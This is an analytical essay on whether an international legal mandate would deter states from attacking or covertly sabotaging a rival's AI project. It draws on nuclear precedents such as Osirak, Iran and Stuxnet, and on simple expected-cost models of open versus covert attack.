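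Most attacks on nuclear facilities have happened during wars. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A state at war has already accepted most of the consequences that an attack would otherwise bring, so legal protection adds little. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s, despite an IAEA resolution against strikes on nuclear installations. Legal authorization would probably do equally little to protect an American or Chinese data centre during a war over Taiwan.

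All the non-nuclear countries that were attacked had undemocratic governments, which suggests that a Chinese AI project would be in more danger than an American one. But Israel, the United States and Britain carried out many of the strikes, and they may distrust autocracies more than China does. The closest precedent between the United States and China came in the early 1960s, when President John F. Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear sites, possibly with Taiwanese saboteurs. According to Fuhrmann, the United States held back partly because it thought the military risks were too great. China had no treaty rights to protect it, so military risk did more than law to prevent an attack in this case.

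### Osirak, 1981

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since the treaty came into force in 1970, and it accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities. In the mid-1970s it bought a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed the reactor before it had started operating.

Twelve days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, defended the agency's inspections there, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981). Inspectors had last checked the fuel in January 1981 and found nothing missing. They had planned another visit for early June but postponed it because of the agency's own meetings. To make much plutonium for bombs, Iraq would have had to surround the reactor's core with a blanket of uranium, which an inspector could see.

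Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor even though it was legally permitted, inspected and dependent on French fuel. Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* estimates that producing enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods, at a reactor where French technicians worked continuously. France would probably have cut off the fuel if it had detected a weapons effort.

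Israel had good reasons to doubt Iraq's intentions. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the French purchase the first actual step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973 and did not recognize it as a state. Later evidence supports Israel's suspicion. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in violation of the treaty.

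Critics also doubted the inspections. Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for several months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, saying the site was unsafe. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and others argued that Iraq could make plutonium between visits, or blind the cameras by declaring a wartime blackout. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed while the inspectors were away, and that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. Making plutonium would also have used extra fuel, which France would have noticed.

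These answers are persuasive about what Iraq could have hidden while it was still cooperating. But a member can leave the treaty on three months' notice, and a clean inspection in 1981 could not show what Saddam would do once he had the plant and the expertise. This was the same commitment problem, although France's control of the fuel reduced it.

The governments involved also disagreed about how soon Iraq could make enough plutonium for a bomb. The CIA thought the reactor could make about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. The most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken Iraq five years to produce by the CIA's estimate and less than eight months by Israel's. Israeli leaders also wanted to strike before the reactor was running, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radiation over Baghdad. They therefore had less reason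 to wait for inspectors to find something.

Past hostility can make even a good inspection unconvincing. In the earlier example, a clean result from a deep inspection lowered the rival's estimate of the probability of danger from 0.3 to 0.083. If the rival had started at 0.9, the same result would have lowered it only to 0.65. An attack would still avert an expected loss of 39, and the rival would lose only 10 by attacking. Fuhrmann similarly argues that rivals tend to assume the worst, and that this helps explain why inspections failed to reassure Israel.

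In the late 1970s, France tried to make Iraq's reactor less dangerous by supplying a new fuel, called Caramel, which was much less suited to making plutonium and couldn't itself be used as the core of a bomb. This would have come close to guaranteeing that Iraq couldn't use the reactor for weapons, but Iraq refused the fuel. France sent highly enriched uranium as first agreed, largely because Caramel was not yet commercially available. Iraq's refusal was probably better evidence of its aims than its treaty membership, since a country that wanted only a research reactor would have had less reason to insist on the more dangerous fuel.

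Israel tried diplomatic coercion before it bombed the Osiraq reactor, according to Ford (2004) in *Israel's attack on Osiraq a model for future preventive strikes*. Reiter describes earlier Israeli sabotage of the reactor's parts in France. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN, nevertheless told the Security Council that Israel had not exhausted its diplomatic options.

### What Israel paid for the raid

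The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor in *Resolution 487* (1981). The resolution noted that Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that the IAEA had found its safeguards satisfactory. It called on Israel not to repeat the attack and to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection, and said Iraq was entitled to redress.

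The resolution imposed no sanctions. Kirkpatrick had said that the United States would accept no decision that harmed Israel's basic interests and was still proud to call Israel a friend and ally. The United States delayed deliveries of fighter aircraft for about two months, and the IAEA suspended technical assistance to Israel. In 1986 the UN General Assembly complained in *Resolution 41/12* that Israel had still not promised to refrain from such attacks, and repeated that Iraq deserved compensation, which Israel never paid.

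Iraq's legal standing helped governments to agree that Israel's 1981 raid on its reactor was wrong, but few did much about it. When Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, hardly any leaders objected. Syria had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had concealed the reactor from inspectors, so the contrast is consistent with the idea that an attacker faces more serious consequences when its target has legal standing. But Syria was also more isolated than Iraq had been, and Israel did not publicly admit to the 2007 raid at the time, which gave other governments less to respond to.

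The raid on Osirak may also have achieved less than it seemed to. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes an American investigation's conclusion that losing the reactor drove Iraq towards a more secret uranium enrichment programme. Reiter thinks the raid might even have sped up Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011), a study of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, is somewhat more favourable. It found that the peacetime raids caused modest delays.

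Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that strikes were most effective long before a threat was imminent, when international law supports them least. Sabotaging an AI project might likewise be most effective while the project was young and looked harmless, when a mandate would probably make an attack hardest to justify.

### Iran before and during the nuclear deal

Iran allows a longer comparison because its legal standing and the depth of inspection both changed several times. Inspectors can check only that a country uses its declared sites as it says, or they can also look for undeclared sites. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that a 1997 agreement called the Additional Protocol strengthened inspections for undeclared sites. Countries choose whether to accept it.

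The table leaves out covert sabotage, which continued through much of this history and included Stuxnet.

| Period | Legal standing of Iran's enrichment | Inspectors' access | Open attacks on the main nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2013 | Security Council demands a halt | Mostly declared sites | None |
| January 2016 to May 2018 | Security Council endorses it within limits | Very deep | None |
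| May 2018 to February 2021 | Endorsement remains, but the United States has left the deal | Still deep, though Iran exceeds the limits from 2019 | None |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Endorsement remains on paper, with Iran far outside the limits | Shrinking | Israel and the United States attack in June 2025 |
| Since September 2025 | Demand for a halt returns, though Russia and China reject it | None at the bombed sites | Israel and the United States attack again in 2026 |

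In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the right to enrich uranium for power stations. The UN Security Council ordered it to stop enriching in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December. Iran continued, and in 2009 it disclosed a second, secret plant near Qom. It therefore lacked permission to enrich, and inspections were not thorough enough to rule out hidden work.

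Yet no government openly bombed the sites during those years. In January 2012, amid press speculation about an Israeli strike, Fuhrmann and Kreps argued that one was less likely than it seemed. Iran had spread its facilities over several places, might have secret ones, and had enough engineers to rebuild. Israel and Iran had also never fought a direct war. A low chance of success, *s*, and this lack of direct conflict may have protected Iran more than legal approval could have.

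The July 2015 deal between Iran and the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union permitted Iran to enrich uranium under strict conditions. Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in bombs, and keep only 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It had to stop enriching at the plant near Qom for 15 years. Inspectors gained daily access to Natanz and could monitor the making of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. The American government estimated that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

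The Security Council unanimously endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in Resolution 2231. Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The resolution came closer than any before it to a mandate for a specific programme that other states feared, and two of the programme's main opponents outside the region, the United States and Britain, voted for it.

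Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did not bind his country, but Israel didn't attack Iran's nuclear sites while the deal was working. An attack would have wrecked an agreement that Israel's main ally had negotiated, so the deal probably gave even a government that rejected it a reason not to attack. The deal also reduced the danger from Iran's nuclear programme. The absence of attacks doesn't show which part of the deal mattered most, because permission, inspection, physical limits and economic benefits all began at about the same time. No one had openly attacked the sites before the deal either, when Iran had much less legal protection.

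President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and the armed groups it supported abroad. Inspectors could not resolve concerns about what Iran might do in 2030 by confirming its compliance in 2018.

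Of all the changes in this history, the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal comes closest to separating the effect of leadership from the effect of compliance, because the United States had a new president while Iran's recorded compliance had not worsened. This suggests that good inspection results don't guarantee that a rival government will keep accepting a programme, especially if the owner's obligations are set to expire. But Trump responded with sanctions, and the United States did not attack the nuclear sites for another seven years.

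### Iran after the deal broke down

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year after the American withdrawal. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent two months later. In 2022 it removed many of the IAEA's cameras. By June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

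Resolution 2231 was still in force, but Iran's programme no longer resembled the one the UN Security Council had endorsed. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations for the first time in almost twenty years. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three of Iran's main nuclear sites on 22 June.

Permission may have been useless once inspection had weakened, but other changes had also made an attack more attractive. Iran was closer to a bomb, so the danger was greater. Iran and Israel had fired on each other directly in April and October 2024, so they now had the history of violent conflict that Fuhrmann and Kreps had found missing in 2012. Israeli strikes had damaged Iran's air defences, which made an attack more likely to succeed. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran had built up partly to deter Israel, was much weaker,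 so Israel had less retaliation to fear. Trump had also returned to office. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

The IAEA's finding gave the attackers a public justification, but it did not prompt their plans, since Netanyahu later said he had ordered preparations months earlier. Red2alert's blog post *Nuclear Deterrence in the Shadow of Preemption* objects that the attack came before the IAEA had referred Iran to the Security Council, while inspections were still in place. It argues that states may learn to keep inspectors out if they are punished more for cooperating imperfectly than for refusing to take part. This is a danger for any AI inspection system, although Iran's case provides little evidence of how rivals treat an owner that complies fully.

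The Security Council adopted no resolution condemning the attacks on Iran, whereas in 1981 it unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor. Iran's breaches made it a less sympathetic victim than Iraq. But the United States had taken part in bombing Iran and could veto any resolution, so the difference between the two outcomes is a poor measure of what other governments thought. A permanent member that attacked an AI project with a legal mandate could also veto any resolution condemning the attack.

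Britain, France and Germany then used a procedure in Resolution 2231 to bring back the old UN sanctions, which took effect again in late September 2025. Iran, Russia and China said the move was legally invalid. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that this war also damaged nuclear facilities.

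By the time of the 2026 attack, Iran had neither uncontested permission nor inspectors at the bombed sites. Its position had been similar in 2006–2013, when nobody openly attacked it, which suggests that legal standing was not the deciding factor in either period. The attackers in 2026 had already struck Iran eight months earlier and survived its retaliation, so they knew far more about what another attack would involve.

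The strikes also ended most of the monitoring. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported in November that Iran had given the IAEA no access to those sites since June 2025. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at Bushehr, which was undamaged, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reported that Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country faced military threats. Iran also cited an American reward for information about its programme, which illustrates the trade-off between inspection and exposure.

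Western governments accused Tehran of stonewalling. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that access was Iran's legal obligation. Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that blaming Iran confused cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Both positions have some merit, because Iran had cut back inspections well before the attack, and the attack led it to cut them much further.

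In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American action against Iran. Events since then make that analogy less reassuring, since the first strikes did not prevent a second war and left outsiders knowing less about Iran's uranium. Similarly, a rival that attacks an inspected AI project may gain a delay but lose its best view of what the owner does next.

### Would anyone have attacked the approved programmes?

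Japan, Germany and the Netherlands all have uranium enrichment plants, accept inspections and face no serious threat of a preventive attack. Their legal standing may have protected them, or their neighbours may not fear them, which may also be why their enrichment programmes were accepted.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this problem for treaties in general in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Governments comply with most treaties, but they argued that many treaties require little that members wouldn't have done anyway. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) examined a commitment by International Monetary Fund members not to restrict certain foreign payments. Countries that made the commitment imposed fewer restrictions, but after accounting for the conditions that had led them to sign, von Stein found little evidence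 that the commitment itself constrained them. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year with a different method and still found an effect, so the dispute was partly about statistics.

Selection could mislead researchers here, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 20 of 100 nuclear programmes frighten a neighbour. Over a decade, each frightening programme has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked and each of the others a 1 per cent chance, whatever their legal standing. If 72 of the 80 harmless-looking programmes win approval but only 8 of the 20 frightening ones do, attackers will on average hit 1.9 per cent of the approved programmes and 6.4 per cent of the rest. Approval would seem to cut the risk of attack by more than two-thirds, though it had no effect.

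*How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (Fuhrmann 2015), an unpublished conference paper, covers 31 countries that could enrich uranium or extract plutonium at some point between 1945 and 2000. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were targets of military disputes about 40 per cent less often than non-members. Once Fuhrmann controlled for power, distance, past conflict and other differences, the estimated reduction in the odds of a dispute was only about 6 per cent, and the data are compatible with anything from a 45 per cent reduction to a 60 per cent increase.

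Fuhrmann also studied attacks on nuclear programmes and serious plans for them. The first estimate suggested, if anything, that treaty members were in more danger, but the selection rules had excluded 21 of the 40 relevant cases. When Fuhrmann restored some of them, including Israel's plans against Pakistan, membership appeared to lower the odds of being targeted by more than three-quarters. None of these estimates was statistically significant. The sample also leaves out Osirak, because it counts Iraq as nuclear-capable only from 1983. With so few cases, adding one raid on a treaty member could noticeably change the result. The paper therefore gives no reliable evidence that membership protects a programme, but it doesn't rule out a large effect.

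A better comparison would start with programmes that some government already wanted to attack, because fear would be high in every case. Fuhrmann's earlier chapter describes several peacetime plans to attack such programmes, and the table also includes Iran.

| Attacker and target | Target's position under the treaty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, early 1960s | No treaty yet | No attack |
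| Soviet Union and South Africa, 1970s | Non-member | No attack |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Member, passing inspections | Attack |
| India and Pakistan, 1980s | Non-member | No attack |
| Pakistan and India, 1984 | Non-member | No attack |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Member, in dispute with inspectors | Negotiated deal |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Member, with a hidden reactor | Attack |
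| Israel and the United States and Iran, 2025 | Member, in breach | Attack |

All three attacks hit treaty members, and none of the planned attacks on countries outside the treaty was carried out. Membership probably didn't make an attack more likely. Iraq and Syria each had a single exposed reactor and little ability to retaliate against Israel, while China, India and Pakistan could have started a major war. But once a government had seriously planned an attack, the target's membership was clearly not enough to stop it. Only Iraq was passing its inspections at the time, so the table has just one case of a planned attack on a programme in good standing.

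If legal standing discourages governments from even planning an attack, this comparison leaves out the programmes that such standing protects. It may also leave out plans that governments abandoned and kept secret.

India and Pakistan, by contrast, got their protection from each other. In 1988, after both had considered striking the other's nuclear sites, they agreed not to do so and to exchange lists of the sites every year. The Stanley Center, an American policy organization, describes this as the only agreement between them that they have "unfailingly implemented". They made it despite fearing each other, and mutual deterrence might explain why, since India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan was close to having a bomb.

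To separate the effect of approval from selection, researchers would need two programmes that frightened their rivals equally, were equally hard to attack and had the same inspections, but differed in legal standing for an unrelated reason. Approval might depend, for example, on which countries held the Security Council's elected seats that year. Such pairs are rare, so records of why leaders cancelled attacks may be more useful. The Indian officials who worried about condemnation were deciding whether to attack a programme they feared, so their testimony is better evidence than decades without an attack on a Dutch enrichment plant. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be documents showing whether a vote in a project's favour changed the mind of a rival that had already decided to sabotage the project.

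## Can authorization deter sabotage that no one admits?

Other governments can punish an attack on an approved AI project only if they know who carried it out. A leader who secretly breaks a promise to respect the mandate also escapes audience costs until someone finds out. Neither problem matters much for a missile strike, because few states could hit a data centre in Texas and American sensors would trace the launch. But if a training run fails, the owner may not know whether anyone sabotaged it, let alone who was responsible.

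A rival would probably start with the least escalatory attacks, which are covert. MAIM's proponents expect some cyberattacks on AI projects to cause little diplomatic fallout. Oscar Delaney writes for IAPS that governments already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would be far outside accepted conduct. Threats of retaliation are poor deterrents against an attacker who expects to stay hidden, though Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

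*Pragmatism and Principle*, an article on intelligence agencies and international law, points out that hiding an act leaves its legal status unchanged but may change the politics around it. A mandate deters mainly through the political consequences of violating it, so a rival that hides its sabotage could violate the mandate without facing any.

### How a legal rule can push attacks out of sight

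Poznansky (2020) argues in *The United Nations and the Accidental Rise of Covert Intervention* that the UN Charter's ban on force rarely stopped the United States from intervening abroad but often led it to hide its interventions. During the Cold War, the United States tried to change Latin American governments openly three times, in the Dominican Republic, Grenada and Panama, and covertly 18 times, in countries including Guatemala, Cuba, Brazil and Chile.

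Poznansky thinks American officials feared that an open violation would make their country look hypocritical and unable to keep its treaty commitments. They were much more willing to act openly when they could find a legal justification, such as self-defence or approval from an international body.

Records from before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba support this. In February 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, wrote that the United States could seize Cuba by direct military action, but that doing so would show it was unwilling to keep its treaties when they conflicted with its interests. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that admitting involvement would mean admitting a violation of the UN's basic rules. The government therefore sent Cuban exiles and tried to conceal its own role. Partly for the same reason, Kennedy moved the landing to a more remote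 place and cut back the air strikes, and the invasion collapsed within three days. The law probably made the attack weaker, though it did not prevent it.

A mandate for an AI project could take away a rival's best public excuse for an open strike without making the rival less afraid, so the rival might turn to sabotage.

Poznansky's evidence is fairly narrow. Responsible Statecraft's *Our covert regime change wars* (2021) notes that his book, *In the shadow of international law* (2020), focuses on four cases of American policy in Latin America, where the targets were far weaker than the United States. His explanation also competes with older ones, which hold that leaders hide interventions to control escalation or avoid opposition at home. If fear of escalation is the main reason, two nuclear powers would hide their sabotage of each other's AI projects whether or not those projects were authorized.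 A mandate would then move few attacks from open to covert, because few would have been open without it.

### Why the victim might keep quiet

During the Korean War, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet pilots were fighting UN aircraft over North Korea. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the war. The Soviet Union kept this secret, and so did the United States until it declassified the documents about half a century later.

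*Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) reviews *Secret Wars*, a book in which the political scientist Austin Carson explains the American silence. Exposure would have let hawks at home demand retaliation, and each government might have misread the other's public response as a wish for a bigger war. Both could limit the fighting by keeping it secret. Carson finds similar behaviour in conflicts from the Spanish Civil War to the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

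An American president who learned that China had damaged an approved AI project might also choose to say nothing. An announcement would bring demands for revenge, and investors and other hackers would learn that the project was vulnerable. But if Washington stayed silent, the governments that the mandate was supposed to bring together would have nothing to respond to. Even when everyone suspects the truth, governments can more easily avoid responding if neither side officially acknowledges the attack.

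A government may also hide a violation to protect the rule. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson studied what American leaders did when they discovered other countries' secret nuclear work. The leaders usually shared the evidence if they hoped to reverse the programme. They concealed it if they thought the programme was irreversible and that publicity would lead other states to break the rules too, either because violations would seem common or because neighbours would feel threatened. The sponsors of an AI mandate could face the same problem, because if they announced that someone had sabotaged an approved project and then punished no one, other rivals would learn that they could safely ignore mandates.

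### The attack rule with a covert option

The earlier rule for attacking can include secrecy. Let *m* be what the rival loses by mounting a covert attack, and *a* the chance that other governments identify it as the attacker. If they do, it suffers the full cost of an open attack, *C*. The expected cost of a covert attack is then

*m* + *a* × *C*

Suppose *m* is 1 and *a* is 0.2. Without a mandate, *C* is 10, so a covert attack costs 3. A mandate raises *C* to 13 but the cost of a covert attack only to 3.6. Suppose also that staying hidden halves the attack's chance of success, from 0.6 to 0.3.

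Without a mandate, a rival that puts the chance of ruin at 0.3 gains 8 on balance from an open attack and 6 from a covert one, so it attacks openly. With a mandate, it gains 5 from an open attack and 5.4 from a covert one, so it switches to sabotage. A rival that puts the chance at 0.2, which the mandate restrained in the opening example, now chooses sabotage with or without a mandate.

With these numbers, a mandate prevents an attack altogether only if the rival's belief is between 0.10 and 0.12. It turns an open attack into a covert one if the belief is between about 0.23 and 0.31, a range four times as wide. The numbers are invented, but the mandate's effect on covert attacks will be small whenever the attacker is unlikely to be caught. Mueller adds that if an attack is cheap enough, a state has little reason to hold back even when success is very unlikely.

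### Stuxnet and the later attacks on Natanz

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz has suffered at least three major acts of sabotage that no government has officially admitted. The first was Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about a thousand centrifuges. For months Iranian scientists could not tell whether they were dealing with bad engineering, faulty parts or sabotage, and some lost their jobs.

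Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. Iran first denied that it had done any harm, then conceded in November that it had caused problems at its uranium enrichment plant. In June 2012, *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built the worm. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) contrasts American officials' anonymous admissions with China's denial that it had stolen millions of American government personnel records.

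| Attack | Iran's response | Who named a culprit | Known consequences for the suspected states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in June 2010 | Denied damage, then conceded some in November 2010 | Anonymous officials, in detail in June 2012, named the United States and Israel | No sanctions; probable Iranian cyberattacks on American banks |
| Explosion at a centrifuge workshop, July 2020 | Called it an incident, then sabotage in August | An anonymous Middle Eastern official named Israel within days | No sanctions; Iran began building a replacement inside a mountain |
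| Power failure, April 2021 | Called it nuclear terrorism the same day | Iran's foreign minister blamed Israel the next day | No sanctions; Iran announced enrichment to 60 per cent |

The states suspected of creating Stuxnet faced only minor consequences. In 2013 a group of legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre unanimously concluded that Stuxnet had been a use of force, but the UN Security Council took no action over it. Many American officials thought the cyberattacks on American banks, which cost tens of millions of dollars, were retaliation. The American government investigated who had told reporters about Stuxnet, and a retired general pleaded guilty to lying to the investigators.

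A detailed public account of who was behind Stuxnet took two years to appear, but Iran blamed Israel for the 2021 power failure within a day. The faster accusation brought no heavier penalty. Few of the governments that could have imposed one were friendly to Iran, and the United States could have vetoed any action by the UN Security Council, so a more popular victim might have received more help.

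Legal standing made no obvious difference either. The Stuxnet attack happened while the Security Council was demanding a halt to enrichment, and the later attacks happened while its endorsement of the nuclear deal was still formally in force. There is no public record of destructive sabotage at Natanz between January 2016 and May 2018, when the deal was working. The deal may have restrained covert attackers in those years, but successful sabotage might also have gone unreported.

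### How long sabotage would delay an AI project

After Stuxnet became public, Western intelligence sources said the earliest date for an Iranian bomb had moved back by several years. Yet Iran replaced the damaged machines within months and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than the year before. Estimates of how long sabotage would delay an AI project are even less certain, because nobody has openly tried to stop one this way.

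In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone could stop a determined state, since developers could rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. In the IAPS essay, Delaney puts the chance that China will expect to be disempowered by an American superintelligence at 70 per cent. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, which implies a 42 per cent chance of both. He gives a 60 per cent chance that Washington would then back down, so his estimate for the whole sequence is about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgements and cover missile strikes as well as sabotage.

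A 2026 simulation of missile strikes gives a rough upper limit on how long an attacker could delay a rival by destroying computing power. Some of the simulated strikes destroyed 90 per cent of a country's AI computing power, and some of those also hit chip factories. No strike in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years, and the victim could recover much of the lost time by giving its surviving chips to its leading company. An attacker could hardly destroy that much equipment unnoticed, so covert sabotage of computing power would probably cause a shorter delay. The simulation didn't cover attacks on software, data or people.

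If sabotage gains only a little time, its effective chance of success is below 0.3, and the mandate is more useful than it appeared from the earlier numbers. If *s* for a covert attack falls below 0.18, the rival at 0.2 gives up covert attack as well as open attack. Backups and spare capacity could therefore make a mandate much more effective by making sabotage less attractive.

If each attack causes only a short delay, a rival could attack repeatedly, but each attack is another chance to be identified. If that chance is 20 per cent each time and the attacks are independent, a rival that attacks five times has a 67 per cent chance of being identified at least once.

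### Finding the attacker

States now find it harder to hide covert action. *Crisis of Secrecy* (de Buchet, 2025) attributes this partly to new investigative technologies and to witnesses who can record events and share the evidence immediately. Winter-Levy gives the example of Bellingcat, a group of private researchers who apparently unmasked the Russian agents sent to Britain to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018.

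The Skripal case also shows that governments can punish an attack that nobody admits. Within weeks of the poisoning, and months before Bellingcat named the agents, more than twenty countries had expelled well over a hundred Russian diplomats. These countries relied on Britain's assessment that Russia was responsible, which Russia denied. Most were British allies that already distrusted Moscow, so the case is weaker evidence of what a wider group of states would do.

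AI sabotage, such as making a training run fail, may be harder to trace than a poisoning because bystanders can't film it. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and way of operating. They add that if autonomous systems carried out the attack, it might be impossible to say who was responsible. AI could also help investigators, and nobody knows whether they or the attackers would benefit more.

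A mandate could require the owner to report suspicious failures to a joint team of investigators and commit other members to respond if the team identified a culprit. Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that governments share more intelligence with international organizations that can keep it confidential. The team would therefore need to protect its sources while revealing enough to persuade states that had no spies of their own.

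The international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban provides a precedent. In 2018 its members gave it the power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in March 2017, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. An AI project might be finished long before such a slow process ended. A duty to investigate would also make it harder for the victim to keep quiet, and Carson sees keeping quiet as a way to prevent escalation.

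Better attribution and a mandate are more useful together than separately. In the table, the assumed chance that investigators identify a covert attacker rises from 20 to 70 per cent, while the other numbers stay the same.

| Rival's belief *q* | Neither | Mandate alone | Better attribution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Open attack | Covert attack | Open attack | Open attack |
| 0.2 | Covert attack | Covert attack | Open attack | Holds back |
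| 0.1 | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |

The mandate deters the rival at 0.2 from attacking openly, and better attribution deters it from sabotage, so it holds back only when both are in place. But the rival at 0.3 is frightened enough to attack even then. Once it can no longer hide sabotage, it attacks openly, which could be far more dangerous than the sabotage it would have chosen under a mandate alone.

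Sabotaging a project with many national partners would antagonize more governments. Each would have lost money and time, and could contribute intelligence to the search for the culprit. More partners would also mean more people with access to the project, and so more suspects. Stuxnet infected computers in dozens of countries without provoking a joint response, but it did little damage outside Iran. Partners that had paid for a wrecked AI project would have a much stronger reason to respond.

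### Sabotage instead of war

A mandate might be worth having even if it only turned open attacks into covert ones. A ruined training run is much less harmful than a missile strike that could start a war between nuclear powers. According to the journalist David Sanger, American officials backed the Stuxnet operation partly to persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz. Israel did not openly attack the plant until 2025, though it had other reasons to wait.

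Repeated sabotage could still lead to war. A project's owner that had suffered several secret attacks might blame a rival for an ordinary equipment failure and retaliate. An attacker might also misjudge how the victim would see a cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats an earlier RAND warning that mutual threats of sabotage could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's AI work almost to the point of paranoia.

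In the same essay, Mazarr recommends better attribution as well as mutual promises not to attack. The channel for serious AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 could also help, because an owner could ask about a suspicious failure before retaliating. An innocent rival would want to deny involvement quickly, but a guilty one would deny it too, so the owner would still need its own evidence.
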